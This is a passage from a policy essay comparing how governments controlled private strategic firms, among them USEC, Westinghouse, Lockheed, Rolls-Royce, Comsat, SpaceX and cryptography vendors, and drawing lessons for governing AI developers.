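The conflict appeared within two years. As market prices fell, USEC earned less from each Russian shipment than it had expected. In 1999 it considered resigning as the government's agent unless it received $200 million, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000). The Department of Energy disputed the company's figures and paid nothing, but USEC stayed. The oversight committee had no procedure for choosing a replacement, although the president had ordered it to establish one. Government Executive (2001) noted that without the Russian supply, many of USEC's customers might have had to buy from foreign producers.

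Private ownership was not to blame for all the trouble with the Russian agreement. GAO counted five interruptions in deliveries by October 2000, three of which occurred because Russia could not sell the natural uranium it received as part of its payment. American officials told GAO that USEC had performed its duties satisfactorily. The physicist Thomas Neff, who had first proposed the purchase, argued in the Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* that USEC's conduct often conflicted with the agreement's public aims. *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'*, from the same publisher, countered that the company's commercial interests supported the programme. The $200 million demand is hard to reconcile with that reply, but the purchases continued until 2013 and covered all 500 tonnes.

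The government was better at restricting USEC than at directing it. In 2002 officials approved a new contract with Russia but refused to let USEC import additional uranium that had never been in a weapon, which they could do simply by withholding approval. GAO's follow-up to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* quotes a State Department adviser explaining that the company should not use its public role to win business that its competitors could not.

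USEC struggled to keep its enrichment plants open. Its shares lost more than 60% of their value between the IPO and October 2000, and in June 2001 it decided to stop enriching uranium in Ohio. The Department of Energy announced it would spend $630 million, partly to keep the idle plant ready to restart. GAO counted 23 transactions between the department and USEC after privatization, six of them for national security (*Department of Energy*, 2015). The Kentucky plant, which used old technology and huge amounts of electricity, stopped enriching in 2013. USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy.

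This left the country with one commercial enrichment plant, in New Mexico. The plant belongs to Urenco, a European company partly owned by the British and Dutch governments, and the rule on foreign ownership of reactors does not cover it. International agreements restrict Urenco's uranium to peaceful uses, so the Pentagon's nuclear weapons programme had to draw on existing American stocks. Inspectors, licences and foreign-ownership rules had kept USEC's technology under control, but they could not make the company profitable or guarantee that it would produce what the state needed.

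### The Westinghouse arrangement

In October 2025 the government arranged to acquire a financial interest in Westinghouse, a private company that designs nuclear reactors. Two Canadian firms, the investment company Brookfield and the uranium producer Cameco, had owned it since 2023. They could own it despite the bar on foreign licence holders because the utilities that buy its reactors hold the operating licences.

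The US government agreed to help arrange financing for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors in the United States. In return, it would receive a "participation interest" entitling it to 20% of any cash that Westinghouse pays out beyond the first $17.5 billion (S&P Global, 2025). The interest takes effect only after the government has made a final investment decision and signed contracts for reactors worth at least $80 billion (World Nuclear News, *Brookfield, Cameco team with US government for AP1000 deployment*).

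The government can also require Westinghouse to hold an IPO if its interest has taken effect by January 2029 and the company's expected value is then at least $30 billion. The interest would then turn into a five-year warrant, a right to buy shares. According to BIC Magazine's *Cameco, Brookfield partner with US government nuclear program*, the shares would equal 20% of the company's public value after subtracting $17.5 billion.

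If the company were worth $30 billion, the government's share would be 20% of $12.5 billion, or $2.5 billion. That is about 8% of the company, as Newsio's *Trump nuclear power investment in Westinghouse could lead to IPO* (2025) reported. If the company were worth $60 billion, the share would be $8.5 billion, or about 14%. Reevely's *U.S. could get 20% share of Westinghouse in US$80B nuclear deal* (2025) described a right to 20% ownership, but under this formula the stake would always be less than 20%.

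These terms concern money and the timing of an IPO. The right to force an IPO takes an important decision away from the owners and would let the government turn its claim into shares it can sell. The government's influence over what Westinghouse builds comes mainly from financing and ordering the reactors. Because the government profits if Westinghouse sells more reactors, it also has a reason to want quick approvals from its own nuclear regulator.

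### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Sam Altman has suggested a regulator for AI like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed an international agency like the one that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the comparison misleads more than it helps. They accept one important similarity, which is that both technologies need scarce materials or equipment. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and a leading AI model requires huge numbers of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. In 2024 the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

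Chips give a government less lasting control than nuclear fuel does. A typical American reactor needs new fuel every 18 to 24 months, so a government that withholds fuel can eventually shut it down. An AI chip keeps working for years without new supplies. Training a leading model takes far more chips than running one copy of it, so a government that cuts off deliveries can delay the next model, but the current one can keep running. The American government also built and owned its enrichment plants, whereas it has to influence chip production through private companies, some of them abroad.

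The line between peaceful and military use of nuclear technology is less clear than Klyman and Piliero suggest when they contrast it with AI, which they argue has no clear line. The same AI model can help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. But nuclear enrichment also serves both uses. If a plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, enriching natural uranium to 4%, for a reactor, takes about two-thirds of the separation work needed to reach 90%, for a bomb. A country with a large civilian enrichment plant therefore already has most of the capacity it needs for weapons.

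Inspectors can manage this danger because they can measure enrichment. If a plant permitted to enrich uranium to 5% enriches it to 20%, a sample will show it. An AI model has no single number that separates safe from dangerous. Officials have to test for many abilities and may miss one, and someone can later retrain a harmless model for a harmful purpose.

Klyman and Piliero also stress that AI development is spread across private companies. In 2023, companies built 51 notable models and governments built two. This count overstates how hard regulation would be, since a regulator might need to license only the few companies with the most capable systems. Copying is a greater problem, because a thief can carry a model's weights on a few disks, while moving reactors and centrifuges across a border is slow and easy to notice. Klyman and Piliero therefore recommend that governments agree to limit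 harmful uses, as they do in outer space, and require companies to assess risks before release, instead of trying to stop the technology from spreading.

The American government also controlled nuclear technology from the start, because it paid for the original research and owned everything that came out of it. When it let companies in, they accepted licences, inspections and secrecy as conditions of entering a business that had been closed to them. AI developers, by contrast, already own their models and sell them to the public, so a law imposing similar conditions would take away freedoms they already have. Congress could create a category like Restricted Data for AI research, but much of that research is already public, and companies would have to keep their own employees from seeing the restricted research until investigators had cleared them.

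Finally, the government was the nuclear industry's main customer in its early years. It was the only lawful American buyer of material for weapons, and the 1964 law committed it to buy plutonium from some private reactors at guaranteed prices until 1971. The Pentagon has been only a small customer of Anthropic. USEC threatened to give up a public task when profits fell, even though it leased its plants from the government. A developer with its own technology and mostly private customers could refuse unprofitable government work more easily.

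## How did governments direct privately owned aerospace companies?

Governments got aircraft makers to build what the armed forces wanted mostly by being their largest customer. These companies were privately owned from the start, and several had sold shares to the public before the Second World War. Nuclear technology, by contrast, belonged to the US government before it let companies into the field.

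### The power of the main buyer

From 1961 to 1967, military contracts were worth about 88% of Lockheed's sales, 75% of McDonnell Douglas's, 67% of General Dynamics's and 54% of Boeing's. The Pentagon seldom had to order these companies to do anything. If it cancelled a bomber, the maker could not sell the aircraft to airlines and needed a licence to export it.

The US government also owned many of the factories. It had paid for most of the wartime expansion, and in 1945 it owned about 71% of the country's capacity to make aircraft and their engines. Companies ran many of these plants during the Cold War, but the government kept ownership of the buildings and usually of the special tooling, equipment that fits only one type of aircraft. A company that gave up a contract therefore lost access to much of what it needed to build the aircraft for anyone else. Lockheed Martin still assembles the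 F-35 fighter in a government-owned plant in Fort Worth, Texas.

In the early 1950s, the Air Force wanted B-47 bombers faster than Boeing could build them, so it had Boeing share the design with two competitors, Douglas and Lockheed. Working in government-owned plants in Oklahoma and Georgia, they built more than 600 of the roughly 2,000 B-47s. Boeing went along because the Air Force was paying for the aircraft and would decide who built the next one. An AI company would probably resist a request to give its best model to a competitor.

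A large buyer can change who owns its suppliers. In 1934 Congress barred airlines that carried the mail from belonging to the same group as an aircraft maker. Few airlines could survive without mail contracts, so Boeing's parent company split into an airline, now United, and two manufacturers. In 1993 the Pentagon told defence executives that its shrinking budget could not support all their companies, and it later helped pay the costs of their mergers. The number of main aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to five. But when Lockheed Martin tried to buy Northrop Grumman, the Justice Department sued to block the merger with the Pentagon's support, and the companies gave it up in 1998.

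The Pentagon has much less of this power over AI developers because it is only a small customer. It also depended on a few aircraft makers, so it could not easily let one of them fail.

### Two rescues in 1971

In 1968 Rolls-Royce, a listed British company, agreed to supply a new engine, the RB211, for Lockheed's TriStar airliner at a fixed price. By September 1970 it expected to spend about £170 million on development, nearly double its first estimate, and each engine would cost more to make than Lockheed had agreed to pay. Rolls-Royce went into receivership, a form of insolvency, on 4 February 1971.

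Edward Heath's Conservative government had come to office promising not to rescue failing companies. But it nationalized Rolls-Royce within weeks of the company entering receivership, because the Royal Air Force and many foreign air forces flew on its engines. The government bought the engine business from the receiver instead of buying the old company's shares, so it did not inherit the contract with Lockheed. This let it negotiate a higher price for the RB211. It also insisted on an assurance that Lockheed would survive to pay for the engines.

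Lockheed had designed the TriStar around the RB211 and could not switch engines without a costly delay. It had also just accepted a $200 million loss on the C-5, a military transport aircraft. Its banks would not lend more without a government guarantee. Congress approved guarantees of up to $250 million in August 1971, by 192 votes to 189 in the House and 49 to 48 in the Senate. The TriStar was a civilian product, but its failure could have bankrupted a company that made the Navy's submarine-launched missiles.

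The US government took no shares in Lockheed, but its loan guarantee gave it considerable power over the company. A board made up of the treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the loans. Lockheed could not pay dividends while they were outstanding, and the law required the board to demand new managers if imprudent management had caused the company's problems. Lockheed stopped using the guarantee in 1977, and the government earned about $30 million in fees.

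Britain became an owner mainly because Rolls-Royce had already collapsed, whereas Lockheed could still borrow with a government guarantee. Rolls-Royce remained hard to supervise under state ownership. The government put its Rolls-Royce shares under a state holding company, the National Enterprise Board, whose directors clashed with Rolls-Royce's chairman. When ministers took Rolls-Royce away from the board in 1979, all its members resigned in protest. American supervision of Lockheed also had gaps. Lockheed bribed Japanese politicians to help sell the TriStar while the US government was guaranteeing its loans, and its two top executives resigned when the bribes became public in 1976.

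An AI developer could put a government in a similar position. If the armed forces relied on the developer's model and the developer could not pay for its computing power, officials would have to rescue the company or find a replacement, even if its military work was profitable.

### The special shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems

Margaret Thatcher's government sold Rolls-Royce on the stock market in 1987 for about £1.36 billion but kept a golden share. Because of this share, Rolls-Royce needs the government's consent to change the clauses in its articles of association that limit foreign shareholdings, set nationality rules for directors and restrict the sale of important parts of the business.

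At first, foreigners together could own no more than 15% of Rolls-Royce, and the government later raised the limit in stages to 49.5%. It agreed to drop the total limit in March 2002, according to Rolls-Royce's *Foreign Shareholding Limit* (2002). Shareholders approved the change on 30 May, as Rolls-Royce (2002) announced, along with looser rules for the board:

| Rule | Before May 2002 | After |
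|---|---|---|
| All foreign shareholders together | 49.5% | No limit |
| One foreign shareholder, or several acting together | 15% | 15% |
| British directors | At least 75% | A simple majority |
| Non-executive chairman | British | Any nationality |

Since then, foreigners have been free to own all of Rolls-Royce, provided that no single holder has more than 15%, so seven unrelated foreign investors could own the whole company. The rule is stricter than Bostrom's cap of 20% per country because it counts investors who act together as one. A coalition of governments with a combined stake above 15% would therefore exceed the limit. The company's articles, last amended in May 2022, still had a section on the special share (Rolls-Royce, 2022).

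BAE Systems is Britain's largest arms maker. The government nationalized its main predecessor, British Aerospace, in 1977 and sold it in two stages, in 1981 and 1985. The government holds a special share that protects a 15% limit on any foreign holder's votes, a British majority on the board, and a rule that the chief executive must be British. It can't use the share to make BAE build a particular aircraft, and relies instead on being a major customer.

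The European Union's Court of Justice was sceptical of golden shares because they can discourage investors from other member states. On 4 June 2002, five days after the Rolls-Royce vote, it ruled against a French golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. France required ministerial approval before anyone could hold more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company. The court accepted that oil supplies were a legitimate concern, but objected that investors could not know when the minister would refuse.

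The same day, the court upheld Belgium's special shares in two energy companies. Belgian ministers could only object to specific decisions after the companies had made them, by a short deadline and on stated grounds that a court could review. In 2003, Britain lost a case over its special share in the airport operator BAA, which stopped anyone from holding more than 15% of the votes.

The court never ruled on Britain's special shares in Rolls-Royce or BAE. EU treaties let governments protect essential security interests in the arms trade, so Britain had a stronger defence for those shares than for its share in airports. Britain has since left the EU, and a 2021 law also lets it review purchases of more than 25% of a company in sensitive industries, including defence and AI, even if it holds no special share.

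### Political influence at Airbus

R Street uses Airbus to argue that even a minority state stake brings political interference. The A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule in 2006, and the French president and the German chancellor then negotiated over which country's plants would lose jobs. Airbus's chief executive called the political interference "a poison". R Street also blames the delay on the structure the governments had imposed. This claim has some support, because French and German engineers used incompatible versions of the same design software, and the wiring from Germany did not fit.

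But the German federal government owned no shares in Airbus's parent company, EADS, when the crisis began. It had influence because Airbus employed thousands of Germans and wanted German orders and loans. In 2012, when Germany still held no direct stake, its opposition was the main reason a planned merger between EADS and BAE failed. The Airbus case is therefore better evidence of the influence governments have over a company with politically important factories than of the influence they gain by owning shares. AI developers employ far fewer people in far fewer places, so politicians have less reason to fight over them in this way.

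### Comsat, a private company with a diplomatic task

In 1962 the United States wanted to build a worldwide satellite network before the Soviet Union did. NASA had paid for much of the technology, and several senators wanted the government to own the network. They filibustered a bill to make it privately owned, and the Senate voted to end a filibuster for the first time since 1927. Congress then created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, as a private, for-profit company.

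Comsat raised $200 million in its 1964 IPO. Telephone and telegraph companies bought half the shares, with AT&T alone taking 29% of the total, and the public bought the rest. Each group elected six directors, and the president appointed three more with the Senate's consent. Foreigners could hold at most a fifth of the public's half.

The three directors appointed by the president could not outvote the other twelve, and they owed Comsat the same duties as the rest of the board. The government's real power over the company came from other parts of the 1962 law. The president could supervise Comsat's dealings with foreign governments, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated its prices and finances, and only NASA could launch its satellites.

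Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their financial contributions. Comsat began with 61% of the votes, so nothing important could pass without its agreement, and it also managed the network. The other members resented this, partly because American manufacturers won most of the contracts. A new agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's votes at 40% and gradually moved management to Intelsat's own staff.

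The American government also used its control of rockets to protect Intelsat from competitors. When France and Germany asked NASA to launch their Symphonie communications satellites, NASA agreed only if the two countries used them for experiments and not for commercial service. They accepted, and the restriction worked for a few years. But it also strengthened the case for a European rocket that the United States could not control. That rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979 and later won about half of the world's commercial launches.

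Comsat lost its special position in 2000, when Congress let Lockheed Martin buy it, and Intelsat became a private company the next year. Bostrom lists Intelsat among the models that others have proposed for governing AI, along with the Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN. Intelsat attracted members because the United States had the best rockets and satellites and was willing to share the service. As other countries caught up, they gained the bargaining power to demand more votes. A country with a large lead in AI could probably set similar terms at first, but it should expect the same pressure if its lead shrank.

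### Satellite export controls

From the late 1980s the United States let its companies launch satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. In February 1996 a Long March rocket carrying an Intelsat satellite built by the American company Loral crashed seconds after lift-off, killing at least six people. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American manufacturer, helped review the accident, and their findings reached the Chinese without an export licence. American officials feared that the advice would help China build more reliable missiles, since space rockets and long-range missiles use much of the same technology.

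President Clinton had moved most decisions on commercial satellite exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which is generally friendlier to trade. Congress reversed this, and from March 1999 the law treated every satellite and satellite part as a weapon, including ordinary television satellites. Manufacturers needed a State Department licence to sell a satellite even to a close ally, and often to discuss technical details with a foreign customer or insurer. Loral later paid $20 million to settle the case over its advice to China, and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, paid $32 million.

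Ownership made little difference to these rules. Loral was a listed company and Hughes belonged to General Motors, but both needed the same licences. Their shareholders complained about lost sales, but the controls lasted 15 years.

American satellite manufacturers lost market share after 1999. According to the industry association, their share of the world's satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from about 63% in 1996–98 to roughly 42% in the following years. In a survey for the Air Force published in 2007, companies blamed export controls for about $2.4 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. The effect of the controls is clear in some cases. After trouble with licences, Canada replaced the American supplier of the main structure for its Radarsat-2 satellite with an Italian one. The French-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised a satellite that Chinese rockets could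 launch because it contained no controlled American parts.

The controls probably don't explain the whole fall. The market shrank after the technology bubble burst in 2000, around the time the satellite-telephone companies Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. European manufacturers were also merging and improving. Customers ordered only about 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so a single order could move a country's share by five percentage points. The $2.4 billion estimate came from companies that wanted looser rules and had to guess which contracts they would otherwise have won. American companies clearly lost some sales because of the controls, but the fall of 21 percentage points is better read as an upper limit on the damage.

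Congress let the president relax the export controls on satellites in January 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014, but the ban on sending them to China stayed. The United States had kept its technology off Chinese rockets, but China bought satellites from Europe and learned to build its own. Controls on AI models face the same problem when a foreign developer can offer a model that is nearly as good.

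### The government's dependence on SpaceX

Government purchasing helped build SpaceX. In 2008, when SpaceX was close to bankruptcy, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. NASA bought a service at a fixed price and let SpaceX own the rockets, whereas the Cold War Pentagon often owned the tools and factories its contractors used. SpaceX could also use the same rockets for private customers and for Starlink, its satellite internet service.

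SpaceX received about a fifth of its 2025 revenue from federal agencies, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It also warned investors that it might launch its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts, because of the cost of complying with federal rules and its plan to put AI data centres in orbit. Lockheed, whose federal share of revenue in the 1960s was more than four times as high, could not have made such a threat in 1965.

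The government would find SpaceX hard to replace. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned it 28 of 54 planned national-security launches, and NASA has relied on its Dragon capsule to carry astronauts since 2020. During a public quarrel with Elon Musk in June 2025, President Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, and the government kept the contracts. Musk controls SpaceX through his supervoting shares, so the other shareholders could not have stopped him from retiring Dragon.

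The US government still has plenty of legal power over SpaceX. The company lists the government's rights to end its contracts without notice, bar it from new ones and revoke its security clearances. SpaceX also can't legally launch its own rockets from the United States without a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration. It needs permission from the FCC to use radio frequencies, and export licences to share controlled technology with foreigners, including those it employs. Its launch sites in Florida and at Vandenberg in California stand on land leased from the government, which has usually kept the improvements when such leases ended.

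These powers are better suited to stopping SpaceX's work than to compelling it. If the government grounded the company's rockets as punishment, military satellites would stay on the ground too. Officials can reduce this problem by paying for competitors. The Space Force gave the other 26 launches to United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin, and NASA is paying Blue Origin to develop a second Moon lander alongside SpaceX's. However, this takes years and only helps if the competitors' rockets work.

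### Who decided where Starlink worked in Ukraine?

SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine in February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began and within hours of a public request from a Ukrainian minister. Ukrainian troops soon relied on it to communicate and to guide drones. SpaceX donated part of the service, and the US government, Poland and others paid for much of the rest. At first, no government had a contract specifying where SpaceX had to provide service.

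In September 2022 Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. Musk refused, saying that SpaceX would become complicit in a major escalation. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected the account, saying it had never been on. Musk later argued that American sanctions on Crimea prevented him from providing the service, and that he would have provided it if the president had ordered him to. The sanctions argument has some basis, since SpaceX says it needs the Treasury's permission to offer connectivity in some sanctioned places. But Musk also cited his fear of escalation, and elected leaders would normally judge that risk.

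Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine where it had been working, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

The Pentagon responded by buying Starlink service for Ukraine under a contract it confirmed in June 2023. The contract gave it a stronger basis for deciding how and where the service would run. SpaceX also offers a military version called Starshield, which Musk said the US government would own and the Space Force would control. The government could therefore solve part of the problem by owning some satellites, without owning any of SpaceX. It would still need the company to launch replacements and probably to help run the network.

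Other governments have noticed the risk. SpaceX told investors that customers might hesitate to rely on its satellites if they feared geopolitical disputes could interrupt service. Grogan has the same worry about military systems that depend on an AI developer's model.

### Can foreigners buy SpaceX?

SpaceX has no equivalent of the British special shares. The registration statement's description of its charter mentions no limit on foreign shareholdings or nationality rule for directors. In its IPO, the company offered up to 55.6 million shares to small investors in the EU, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), and SpaceX's *Launch of UK Retail Offer* (2026) invited British investors to take part. The EU offer covered at most 0.4% of the company and less than 0.1% of the votes.

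General laws limit foreign ownership of SpaceX. Because it does classified work, the company is subject to the rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). It is also subject to reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Both processes let officials judge each investor separately instead of applying a fixed cap.

Communications law also requires a company with certain radio licences, such as those for ordinary telephone service, to get the FCC's approval before foreigners can own more than 25% of its American parent. How far this rule applies to SpaceX depends on which licences it holds and how it sells each service. SpaceX is far from the limit in any case, because Musk, an American citizen, has nearly half the shares, and foreigners would have to own almost half of the rest to reach 25%.

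## Why did governments give up most restrictions on cryptography?

Cryptography protects messages with mathematics. Anyone who knows a good method and has a computer can use it. Unlike reactors and rockets, it requires no fuel, factory or launch site that governments can control. Until the 1970s, few people outside government knew the best methods. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, dominated the field in the United States. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), companies sold some simple equipment, but the government classified the most advanced techniques and kept them largely for soldiers, diplomats and spies.

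### How the NSA lost its near-monopoly

An encryption method scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the recipient needs to unscramble it. In the 1970s banks and other businesses began sending money and records between computers and wanted a method they could all use. In 1975 the government's standards bureau proposed one that IBM had developed, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA recommended changes to IBM's design, and the key shrank from 128 bits to 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all became about 5 billion trillion times less work for an attacker. Other changes made the method stronger against an attack that few outsiders knew about. The bureau published the standard in full in 1977, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it.

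Academics made the other breakthrough in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. Before this, people had to exchange the key in advance, often by courier, which would be impractical for millions of strangers shopping online. British intelligence had discovered much the same mathematics a few years earlier and kept it secret until 1997, but Diffie and Hellman found it independently.

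### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor from disclosing a patent application, even if the inventor did all the work privately. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, received such an order for an encryption device. The university protested publicly, and officials lifted the order within about two months. Researchers could also easily avoid the law by publishing their work without applying for a patent.

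The NSA also had little success restricting conference talks. In 1977 one of its employees, acting unofficially, warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman's group might break export law because foreigners could hear it. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyers and gave the talk anyway.

Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe how the government then sought the kind of power over cryptography research that it had over nuclear research, which is secret from the moment somebody does it. The NSA hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency. The voluntary reviews began in 1980, and by 1996 the NSA had requested only a few changes.

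The agency also tried to gain influence over research by funding it. In 1980 it offered to replace the National Science Foundation as the funder of all unclassified work on cryptography, which would have let it check every proposal for material that should be secret. The White House decided that both agencies would continue to fund the field. The government had therefore lost control of the research well before software companies had billions of dollars at stake.

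### Export rules that weakened encryption at home

The government had more success with products. It classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence for each foreign sale and had to name the final customer. That was impractical for software sold through shops and resellers. Officials who licensed ordinary dual-use goods had to consider whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere, but the munitions law did not require this.

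No law restricted the use of encryption inside the United States, but the export rules weakened it there too. Diffie and Landau, who both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A separate domestic version cost extra, had to work with the foreign one, and made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold everyone the weaker product. Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys, but many used the 40-bit export version because it was easier to download.

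The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and an ordinary personal computer could try them all in about a month. The same computer would have needed about 5,500 years for a 56-bit key. Widespread use of even 40-bit encryption would have made the NSA's work much harder, because its equipment had to select messages worth recording within a fraction of a second.

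Lotus, a software company that IBM owned, tried a compromise in 1996. The international edition of its Notes program used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits, so the agency still had to search only 40. In 1997 a Swedish newspaper reported that members of parliament and government officials in Sweden were using this edition. The US government had obtained this access without owning any IBM shares, but foreign customers lost trust in the product.

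### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls with DES. Police and intelligence agencies feared that phones they could not tap would soon become common. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced an alternative, the Clipper chip, which used a stronger, classified encryption method from the NSA and gave the government a way to listen to calls.

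Each chip had a permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of it. When two people started a call, their devices agreed on a temporary key for that conversation. The chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key and sent the result along with the call. Police with a warrant could record the call, get both halves of the permanent key, use it to decrypt the temporary key, and then listen to the conversation.

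AT&T agreed to use the chip. It was one of the most widely held companies in the United States, but its dispersed ownership did not make it resist. The resistance came from customers, and few people bought the phones. Foreigners had little reason to buy a phone that the American government could tap, and outside experts could not check the classified method. Almost all the written comments on the standard opposed it, but the government adopted a voluntary version in February 1994. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could block police access by sending false key data. The chip checked the data with a 16-bit code, so a user needed at most 65,536 attempts, or about an hour, to find false data that the chip would accept.

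### Phil Zimmermann and the book that computers could read

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and released it free in 1991. An acquaintance put it on American computer networks, and copies soon spread abroad. PGP used much longer keys than the export rules allowed. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann from 1993 and presented evidence to a grand jury, but dropped the case in January 1996 without explaining why.

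By then MIT Press had published the program's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not try to stop it, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition to produce a version that nobody had exported electronically. Officials had already let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook containing encryption programs, but required a licence for a diskette with the same programs.

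Zimmermann had no shareholders or foreign sales to protect when he released PGP. Prosecuting him might have frightened other programmers, but it could not have retrieved the copies already distributed.

### The Bernstein ruling

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence, because foreigners could read anything he put online. He sued in 1995, and a district judge ruled for him. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel upheld the decision by two votes to one.

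The panel reasoned that the First Amendment protected source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, much as other mathematicians use equations. The export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published, because they let officials hold up publication without a firm deadline or court review.

This victory was narrow. The panel did not decide whether the Constitution protects finished software that only a machine reads. The full appeals court withdrew the opinion that September to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent. Another judge had rejected Karn's similar challenge in 1996. The government faced a serious risk of defeat, but the courts did not force it to abandon export controls. Bernstein's case would give limited help to an AI developer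 who wanted to publish model weights, because people cannot read weights as they read source code.

### The retreat of 1996 to 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. The limits then rose in steps:

| From | What companies could export | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | Approved methods only |
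| January 1997 | Products with 56-bit keys | A commitment to develop key recovery within two years |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products, and stronger ones for banks, insurers, health care and online shops in more than 40 countries | A one-time technical review |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length | A one-time technical review, and no sales to embargoed countries |

Clipper's successor was key recovery, in which companies or outside agents, instead of the government, would keep spare keys that police could obtain. It attracted few customers, for much the same reason as Clipper. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for about $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, so even the new 56-bit limit was too low to protect a bank.

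Support for the controls was also weakening in Washington. In 1996 the National Research Council recommended that the government promote encryption widely. Its panel included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA, so officials could not dismiss its members as outsiders who did not understand intelligence. By 1999 more than half the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

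The January 2000 rules also let programmers publish encryption source code online if they told the government where to find it. Diffie and Landau report that the industry saw the changes as a victory. The old limits did not return after the terrorist attacks of 2001, as Diffie and Landau say in the title of a later article, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*.

### How much did ownership contribute?

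The companies argued that export controls were costing them a lot of money. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* estimated that they could lose up to $60 billion in sales by the end of the 1990s, a figure that a lobby group of computer-company chief executives had circulated. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that the controls would cost the economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years.

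These numbers are weak evidence. Sums this large make sense only if they include whole computer systems that customers might reject because of poor encryption. Like the satellite makers' estimate, they also relied on guesses by companies that wanted looser rules. The National Research Council's much lower estimate was that the controls affected a market worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* adds that lost sales alone are a poor measure of economic cost because they leave out other gains and losses. For example, engineers who cannot work on one product may build another.

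The evidence that customers could buy encryption elsewhere is better. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, recalls that the US government first claimed there were no foreign products, then dismissed them as inferior after several studies found hundreds. A 1999 survey by George Washington University counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, and 167 of those products used strong methods. The German company Brokat sold European banks software that added 128-bit encryption to American browsers limited to 40 bits. In 2000 the US government itself chose a Belgian design to replace DES.

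American companies also looked for ways around the rules. In 1997 Sun announced that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Russian company in which it owned 10%. American officials investigated whether Sun had given Elvis+ technical help, which would have required a licence. In 1998 the American owner of PGP had a Swiss company build an international version from the printed source code. RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired two local programmers to develop products there. An American company could therefore use a foreign business, even one it wholly owned, to sell encryption that it could not export from the United States, as long as the technology and help came from elsewhere.

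Private ownership mattered because managers cared more about foreign sales than about helping the NSA read foreign messages. A state-owned software company might have accepted weak encryption as part of its job. The shareholders' nationality made little difference, since an entirely American-owned company with customers in Germany had the same reason to lobby against the restrictions. The companies' complaints were credible because they had foreign competitors.

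Other causes would have applied no matter who owned the companies. Researchers published the methods, people copied software almost for free, and PGP spread without a company behind it. Ownership therefore explains little about why the government lost control of research around 1980. It explains more about the timing of the government's retreat in the late 1990s, when a rich industry needed secure online payments. Private satellite makers had to wait 15 years for similar relief, but they had far fewer customers and allies in Congress, and they made hardware that people couldn't share online like software.

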